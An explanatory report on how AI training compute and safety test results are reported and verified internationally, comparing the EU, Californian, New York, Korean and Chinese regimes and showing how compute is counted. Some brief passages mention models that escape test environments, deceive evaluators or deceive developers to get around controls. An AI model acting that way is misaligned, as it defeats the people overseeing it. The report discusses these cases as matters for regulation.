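# International reporting of AI training compute and safety evaluations, and why some states see verification as control

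## What reporting and verification mean, and where the dispute lies

International reporting of AI training compute and safety evaluations means telling other states, or an international body, how much computation was used to train a frontier AI model and what tests of its dangers found. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Most international reporting is still only proposed, but several governments already require developers to report this information domestically. States disagree about whether the information should be shared abroad and whether anyone abroad may check it.

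The usual argument for international reporting and verification is that AI's dangers cross borders. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, as saying in November 2026 that models may come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere".

### Training compute and safety evaluations

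Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 AI chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the calculation is 10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶).

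The speed of Larkspur's cluster, 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is easily confused with the total compute used in training. Half as many chips running for 200 days would reach the same total at half the speed. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, uses the total. An agreement could limit speed instead, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. A limit on the total covers a developer who trains for a long time on a small cluster, while a limit on speed applies to a cluster before anyone has trained a model on it.

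Governments care about what a model can do and might do, but this is much harder to establish from outside than the number of operations used to train it, so they count operations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views are not the UN's own, argues for monitoring compute. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it. The data centres are physical and hard to miss, and their chips can be counted and their output measured. Few companies have enough chips, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Chips can also be withheld from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely.

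Compute also correlates loosely with capability. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists it, along with data and model design, as a correlate of what a model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on the possibility that dangerous abilities will need less compute over time. A fixed threshold would then miss more and more of the models it was meant to catch. A high compute figure is therefore a reason to examine a model closely, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

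A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its built-in protections hold. Larkspur's testers might give two groups of biology students the same hard planning problem, one relevant to making a pathogen, and let only one group use the model. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the students who used the model scored much higher, that would suggest the model gives real help to someone who means harm.

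*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical rule of this sort, under which developers would have to test frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and demonstrate the reduction with further tests before releasing the model on a large scale. It also notes that even if inspectors could confirm that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a test, somebody would still have to determine whether X and Y were the right thresholds.

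### Reporting, publishing, verifying, enforcing

Larkspur now has a compute figure and a test result. If it reports them in a formal statement, it has made a declaration. The term also covers statements by states about their compute, training runs or test results. Arguments about "transparency" or "oversight" tend not to distinguish between the different things that can happen to a declaration next.

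Reporting means giving information to someone entitled to receive it, who may have to keep it secret, while publishing makes it available to everyone, including competitors and foreign intelligence services. Larkspur could report its 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a ministry and publish nothing. The Noahpinion piece argues that companies should publish more because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics. That is plausible for a compute total, but less reassuring to a government worried about disclosing the location of a data centre.

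Verification is a check by another party that a declaration is true and complete. Truth and completeness need different checks, because Larkspur's figure could be exactly right while a second cluster it never mentioned trains another model. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the job into confirming that declared computing was what the developer claimed and confirming that no large undeclared computing took place. They note that even a perfect set of safety tests doesn't help with a hidden model.

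Verification also needs something definite to check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, treat turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" as a separate task. "We used no more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP" is such a claim, while "We trained this model responsibly" is too vague to check.

Enforcing means imposing a consequence when a party breaks the rules. In the nuclear field, different bodies do the checking and the enforcing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, as Baker and colleagues describe.

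Any of these acts can occur without the others. In September 2026, six American companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. A company that ignores it faces no stated consequences, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They would then be subject to outside checking without any statute or penalty.

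### Where a report can go

Suppose Larkspur is based in State A. It may report a training run only to State A's government, so that no other government knows about the run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines one arrangement in which the developer notifies its host government before training starts, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. The board's version would also allow notice to an international body.

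Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, argued at a 2024 summit that an international regime would help catch developers who split training between providers and countries to escape scrutiny (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024). Suppose Larkspur does half its run in State A and half in State B, so that each government sees about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both have set a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, neither learns that the whole run exceeded it.

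State A's government may instead pass the report to State B. It could send the full report, a summary, or only a notice that something has gone wrong. The closest real case is of the last kind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which describe the channel in nearly identical words. Neither quoted passage mentions compute or test results. At the time neither government had explained what counts as an incident or which agency would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before a November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of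 sharing best practices for testing advanced models, which would disclose much less than sharing the test results.

A more basic obstacle, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper commentary, is that leading companies in both countries do not give their own governments the information they would have to share through such a channel. Such channels are also fragile. The two countries opened an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

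The remaining option is to send reports to an international body, which could compare declarations from many states and detect a training run split between two of them. Trager acknowledged that customers of compute providers want confidentiality, which he would protect by reporting only metadata where possible, and that states may need exceptions for national security. Those exceptions could exempt much of what the regime is meant to cover, since major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security matter.

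As of December 2026, some reporting duties exist in domestic law, but there appears to be no binding international duty to report training compute or test results. The European Union is a partial exception, because its law requires developers to report to a common European office, though within a single legal order. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to report on how they carry it out, but does not require anyone to declare compute or test results. The OECD's reporting framework for AI developers is voluntary.

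Political appeals have multiplied this autumn without changing that. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched in September, had the support of 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November. It invites UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* explains that the call is not binding and creates no agency. Signatories of the Paris Call, a November declaration, agreed to disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they carry. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this, and neither the United States nor China has signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres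 asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Gill had said beforehand that the proposal was neither a treaty nor regulation.

### The dispute in its simplest form

State A has the best AI models. State B is two years behind and is building data centres as fast as it can. Under a proposed agreement, both would declare every large training run and let inspectors check the declarations.

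The timing looks suspicious to State B. State A trained its leading models before the rule existed, while State B would have to catch up under observation. State B's declarations would tell outsiders how many chips it has and where they are. If State A or its allies supply those chips, the declarations would also show them what to cut off. This concern is plausible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote its brief partly to show how verification could ease an arms race, but the reporting system it describes could reserve access to compute for certified developers from participating jurisdictions, and someone would have to decide who gets certified. The board concedes that the ability to withhold chips makes compute contested, because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

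State A worries instead that inspections will leak information. Inspectors who learn how large a cluster is, or how long a run took, may learn something about how to build the model. The board calls this a "transparency-security tradeoff" and thinks it is most severe where basic facts such as location or computing capacity reveal other strategic secrets. President Trump expressed a similar general reluctance in September, when he said that a country in the lead is not willing to share. He was talking about joint development of AI, not inspections, but inspections also involve sharing information.

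The same government can have both fears. State B has its own secrets to protect, and State A wants to see what State B is doing, because a state that limits itself while its rival does not may fall behind. Each would like to inspect the other more than it is inspected itself. States with no frontier developer have a different stake. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit there that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

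Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a check can be kept separate from control over the party being checked. Some of the technology combines the two. Baker and colleagues describe hardware that would verify compliance by blocking forbidden uses, which is also enforcement, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also argue that verification could allow looser export controls, which should appeal to State B. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless uses as well as military ones. If it could verify how buyers use the chips, it might be able to drop some of the blanket bans. Verification would then reduce State A's control, but only if State A chose to loosen its restrictions, and State B has no reason to count on that unless the agreement commits State A to it.

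### Legitimacy

States' beliefs about a regime can determine whether they join it and whether they stay. Legitimacy here means the belief, among those subject to a regime, that it has the right to make and apply its rules. Researchers can study this belief by interviewing officials, comparing speeches with votes, or observing whether a government keeps following a rule that has become burdensome. Speeches alone are weak evidence, because a government that only wants better terms also has reason to call the current ones illegitimate.

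Whether the regime is fair is a separate question from whether it is believed to be fair. A survey cannot settle it, because the answer requires an argument about what states owe one another. Political scientists often call the belief "sociological legitimacy" and use "normative legitimacy" for whether the regime deserves that belief.

Fairness and legitimacy do not always go together. Suppose inspectors treat State A and State B equally, but all of them are citizens of State A. State B may well turn them away, even though no inspector has done anything unfair. Or suppose a treaty permanently caps training compute at a level State A passed years ago, and State B gladly accepts it in return for cheap access to State A's models. State B's government might regard the treaty as legitimate, but its citizens could still have good grounds to call it unfair.

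## The reporting duties already in force

Developers of the largest AI models must already report to authorities in the European Union, California, South Korea and China. New York's reporting law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Training compute helps determine who must report in all of these places except China, where the duties begin when a company opens a service to the public, regardless of how much compute the model used. Only EU law expressly requires developers to provide the compute information.

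### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities or impact put them among the most advanced. The law presumes that a model is in this group once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review.

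The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it, which usually happens first. Larkspur, the imaginary developer whose cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on day 29 of its 100-day run. But because it planned to use 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the start, its two weeks begin once the plan is firm, possibly before training starts. The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold, which in practice means a compute figure or an estimate. Larkspur may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

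Developers keep fuller documentation and hand it over only on request. It covers the number of operations, the training time and the energy used. For systemic-risk models, it also includes safety evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and national authorities can demand all of it.

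Companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send the AI Office more information without being asked. The code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to sending the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a systemic-risk model, or up to 15 working days later if they have sent an interim version. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, and sets out the evaluations, with some sample inputs and outputs. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators, or the company's reasons for not using such evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, so it has to show compliance another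 way.

Incident reporting is also split between the Act and the code. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, so a model that escapes its test environment but causes no harm may not qualify.

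Officials who receive any of this information must protect trade secrets and national security interests. They may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, provided the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. They could therefore legally pass a compute declaration to another government under such an agreement, but the Act does not require them to do so.

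The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments passed in July, left the duties on systemic-risk models essentially unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Enforcement against model developers began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

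The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August; Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German outlet Heise, connects the safety requests with incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. It adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

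The EU AI Office probably doesn't have enough people for this. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before putting a model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the law, it must stop representing the developer and tell the AI Office why.

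Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, much of this European law applies in practice to foreign companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms and said that the United States would not accept it. The standard reply, that nobody has to sell in Europe, is a better answer to a company than to its government, which had no vote on the rules and may not want details of its leading models held in Brussels. The Act makes one large concession to states by exempting AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research and development before release, apart from the early notice. A model that a company uses only internally can still count as being on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the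 company needs it to provide a service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Larkspur's cluster would need 289 days to reach that threshold, so its 100-day run triggers only the European duty. Most of the Californian reporting duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

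SB 53 relies heavily on publication. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it explains why, and it must keep the full text for five years. The state does not ask for the compute figure, and each company determines for itself whether it has passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

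Some information goes only to the California Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement is unusual because it covers models that the public has never seen. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office is to publish anonymised annual summaries.

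*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes these incidents as including the theft of model weights and loss of control. The statute as enacted is narrower, counting either one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and hurt nobody, SB 53 would not clearly require the developer to tell California. The definition does include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

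The New York legislature passed the original, tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act uses the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

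Neither law exempts foreign companies. California's definition covers anyone who trains a large enough model, although a court would still need some connection between the company and the state. New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The complaint about making rules for others has also come up within the United States. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump objected, among other things, that some state AI laws reach beyond the state's borders. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

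### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set by government decree, currently 10²⁶ FLOP, and which also meet criteria for how advanced and risky they are. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which decides the method of submission. The Act itself does not require the operator to declare how much compute it used and, unlike the Californian and European rules, sets no separate deadline for reporting an incident.

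The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Foreign companies above certain levels of revenue or Korean users must appoint a domestic representative, who submits the safety results on their behalf. The ministry can investigate and order corrections. A company that ignores such an order or fails to appoint a representative can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and losing the Korean government's goodwill might matter more.

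### China

China regulates AI models through the services that use them. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September that the key question is whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Some of these steps come before launch.

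The assessment uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which the provider builds under a national standard that took effect in November 2025. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly concern politics, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. A developer could pass without measuring whether its model helps anyone build a weapon. Regulators can also inspect training data, labelling rules and algorithms, but must keep business secrets confidential. The Interim Measures do not require developers to report how much compute they used.

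Zhao points to China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, which also names the dangers of models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is guidance and gives no outside evaluator a right of continuing access to a laboratory. General cybersecurity rules from 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within one hour and other network operators within four. These are the shortest deadlines in this field, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents, so they may not cover a dangerous test result. Providers that break the rules face orders to correct the problem, suspension of the service, and fines under the cybersecurity and data laws.

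China's filing rules may not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhao notes that merely releasing the weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. The exception would be a large one in China. In *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of Chinese policy to May 2026, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on the Hugging Face platform since the start of 2025. European law's exemptions for open models do not apply to those with systemic risk, so a Chinese company that released a large enough model openly in Europe could have to send Brussels a compute notice without having filed anything about the model in Beijing.

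The Chinese measures apply to foreign services that reach mainland users, and the CAC can have those services blocked. This rarely affects frontier models, since the leading American developers do not offer their models in mainland China.

### The five laws compared

| | European Union | California | New York | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026; grace period for fines | August 2023 |
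| **Who reports** | Companies placing a model on the EU market | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Operators of the AI system | Providers of public generative AI services |
| **Trigger** | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP plus further criteria | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
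| **Compute** | Evidence in the notice; details on request | No figure required | No figure required | No figure named in the Act | No figure required |
| **Tests** | Results on request; Model Report at release under the Code | Published summary at release; quarterly summary on internal use | Published safety information, close to California's | Results of risk assessment and reduction | Security assessment, mostly of content |
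| **Incidents** | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | No separate deadline in the Act | 1 or 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| **Recipient** | AI Office; national authorities in some cases | Office of Emergency Services; the public | State authorities; the public | Ministry of Science and ICT | CAC and other regulators |
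| **Confidentiality** | Trade secrets and security interests protected | Redactions allowed; incident reports exempt from records requests | Redactions allowed | No duty to publish the results | Officials must protect secrets |
| **Highest penalty** | 3% of world turnover or €15 million; recall | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won | Suspension; fines under other laws |

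### Washington's reporting rule and the accord that followed

For a little over a year, the United States had the most ambitious compute reporting rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

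The order also covered hardware, which none of the five laws does. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in a single, closely networked data centre. Even at a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, Larkspur's 10,000 chips would have reached only 10¹⁹, a tenth of the threshold. The order separately directed the department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Foreign governments had no say in this requirement, which looked to them more like surveillance of their companies than safety reporting.

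Some reporting did take place. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report safety test results. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not change the Act, so a president could revive the duty without a new law. For now, no federal rule requires developers to report training compute.

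On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the accord by the legal test for agreements under the US committee that screens foreign investment, where the author used to negotiate. Such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" put in place four layers of controls and audits. According to the commentary, a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken the promise. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The commentary finds the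 voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 more detailed.

That verdict came before the accord had any deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams by 31 December, the same deadline as for their outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Someone could at least check whether these deadlines are met. But the accord still doesn't require reports to a regulator, so the auditors' findings may stay with the companies that pay them.

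### Voluntary channels between countries

Two international arrangements collect or produce information about advanced AI, and neither carries a penalty. One is the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has run the framework since it opened in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on how they apply the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD publishes the answers.

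The questions in the OECD framework cover how a company identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, among other topics. The answers are prose that mostly describes procedures, and the OECD does not check them. A company can explain at length how it tests models without giving any results, and the form has no field for FLOP. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several large Japanese companies. Meta and the Chinese developers did not take part, and some participants train no frontier models. The framework is useful for comparing what companies say about their own practice and for preparing common definitions.

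The other arrangement is a network of government testing bodies. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

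The network works on testing methods, and developers do not file reports with it. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results, first with standard benchmarks, then across languages and with AI agents. Small differences in method changed the scores, which matters when one state relies on another's figures. Each institute learns about unreleased models under its own arrangements with developers, and membership doesn't oblige it to share what it learns with the others.

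### What the two leading governments do not receive

Washington and Beijing lack the information that their planned incident channel would carry, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin wrote in October. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, they trace the gap to each country's own rules and institutions.

In the United States, they write, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. A presidential task force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to make its recommendations binding. The government also has limited capacity to run its own tests. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre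 has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

China's government, by contrast, has plenty of power over technology companies, and the CAC has recently demanded safety testing and protection against loss of control. But responsibility is spread over the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the main planning agency and others, with no single specialised body for AI safety. Some agencies lack technical skill, and many of the people who have it work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records. Officials have visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, which suggests that the government can get information when it wants to. But visits are a poor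 substitute for a duty to report, because officials have to know when to go and what to ask.

The legal texts largely support the argument, with two qualifications in the United States. The federal government learns some things through voluntary testing agreements with developers, and SB 53 allows, but does not require, California to pass incident reports to it. Neither would give another country much to rely on, since developers can leave the voluntary agreements and California's definition of an incident omits so much.

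Lee and Hedlin want the United States to make testing of frontier models mandatory and to give outside auditors a clear mandate and a duty to report. An industry body or a government agency would choose and pay the auditors. In China, they would have the CAC set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop and validate the tests. Their proposals focus on incidents and dangerous capabilities, so reporting on compute would require further measures. Since the 2023 US order was revoked, neither country has had a published rule requiring developers to routinely report how much compute they used. American companies that sell large models in the EU do have to provide evidence of their compute use, so the EU has a firmer claim to this information about American models than the US government does.

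## Choosing the threshold and counting the compute

A compute threshold works only if different people measuring the compute used in the same training run get roughly the same answer. Developers can calculate it from the model and its training data, or from the chips used to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators ask for both figures.

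### Two counts of the same run

Language models consist of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. That gives the first formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

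Suppose Larkspur doubles its cluster to 20,000 chips and trains a model with 400 billion (4 × 10¹¹) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second formula ignores the model and counts what the hardware did:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. It is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If each of Larkspur's 20,000 chips has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the run achieves 40% of that for 60 days (5.18 million seconds), the total is 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (5.18 × 10⁶), or about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

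A 15% gap between the two estimates is not a concern. The first formula leaves out some of the work, such as comparing distant parts of a long text, while the second includes everything the chips did. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the simple formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵. Across 23 models with enough public information, hardware and model-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which for Larkspur is 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

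All three figures are above 10²⁵, so Larkspur must notify the European Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models if it wants to sell the model in the EU. None is near 10²⁶, so the run triggers no compute-based duty in California, New York or South Korea.

Outsiders can easily get the hardware figure wrong. Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, so Larkspur's total could be anywhere from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who knew only the number of chips and days, and multiplied by peak speed, would get 1.04 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that Larkspur had broken Californian law by not reporting. A declaration that gives the wrong number format can also be off by a factor of two, because chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

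A bigger mistake is possible with the model-based count. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct count is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Including all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

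Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count if a regulator can use only one, because it is simple and lets developers keep the model's design and dataset size private. But developers still have to reveal the size of the cluster, which a government may consider more sensitive than the company does. An advantage of the model-based count is that developers can calculate it before training starts.

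### What counts as training

Using either formula requires deciding which computing belongs to the model. The AI Act's explanatory text includes activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, which could cover a great deal. Erben and colleagues suggest a narrower approach, counting only computing that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state.

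Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, clearly counts under this rule. It used to add little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form added about 1% to the total for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek later used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, mostly to teach it to reason. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. A developer that used just under 20% on such training could therefore omit details of the stage that made its model much more capable.

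Fine-tuning can also change who counts as a model's provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larkspur's model, that threshold would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could retrain it quite heavily without taking on a provider's duties.

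In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing goes into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss 99.8% of the computing. The gap is smaller for language models. If a model writes ten answers of equal length and learns from one, the writing takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used in learning, and the simple formula counts only the six. Erben and colleagues would also count the attempts, because the attempts depend on the model's current state.

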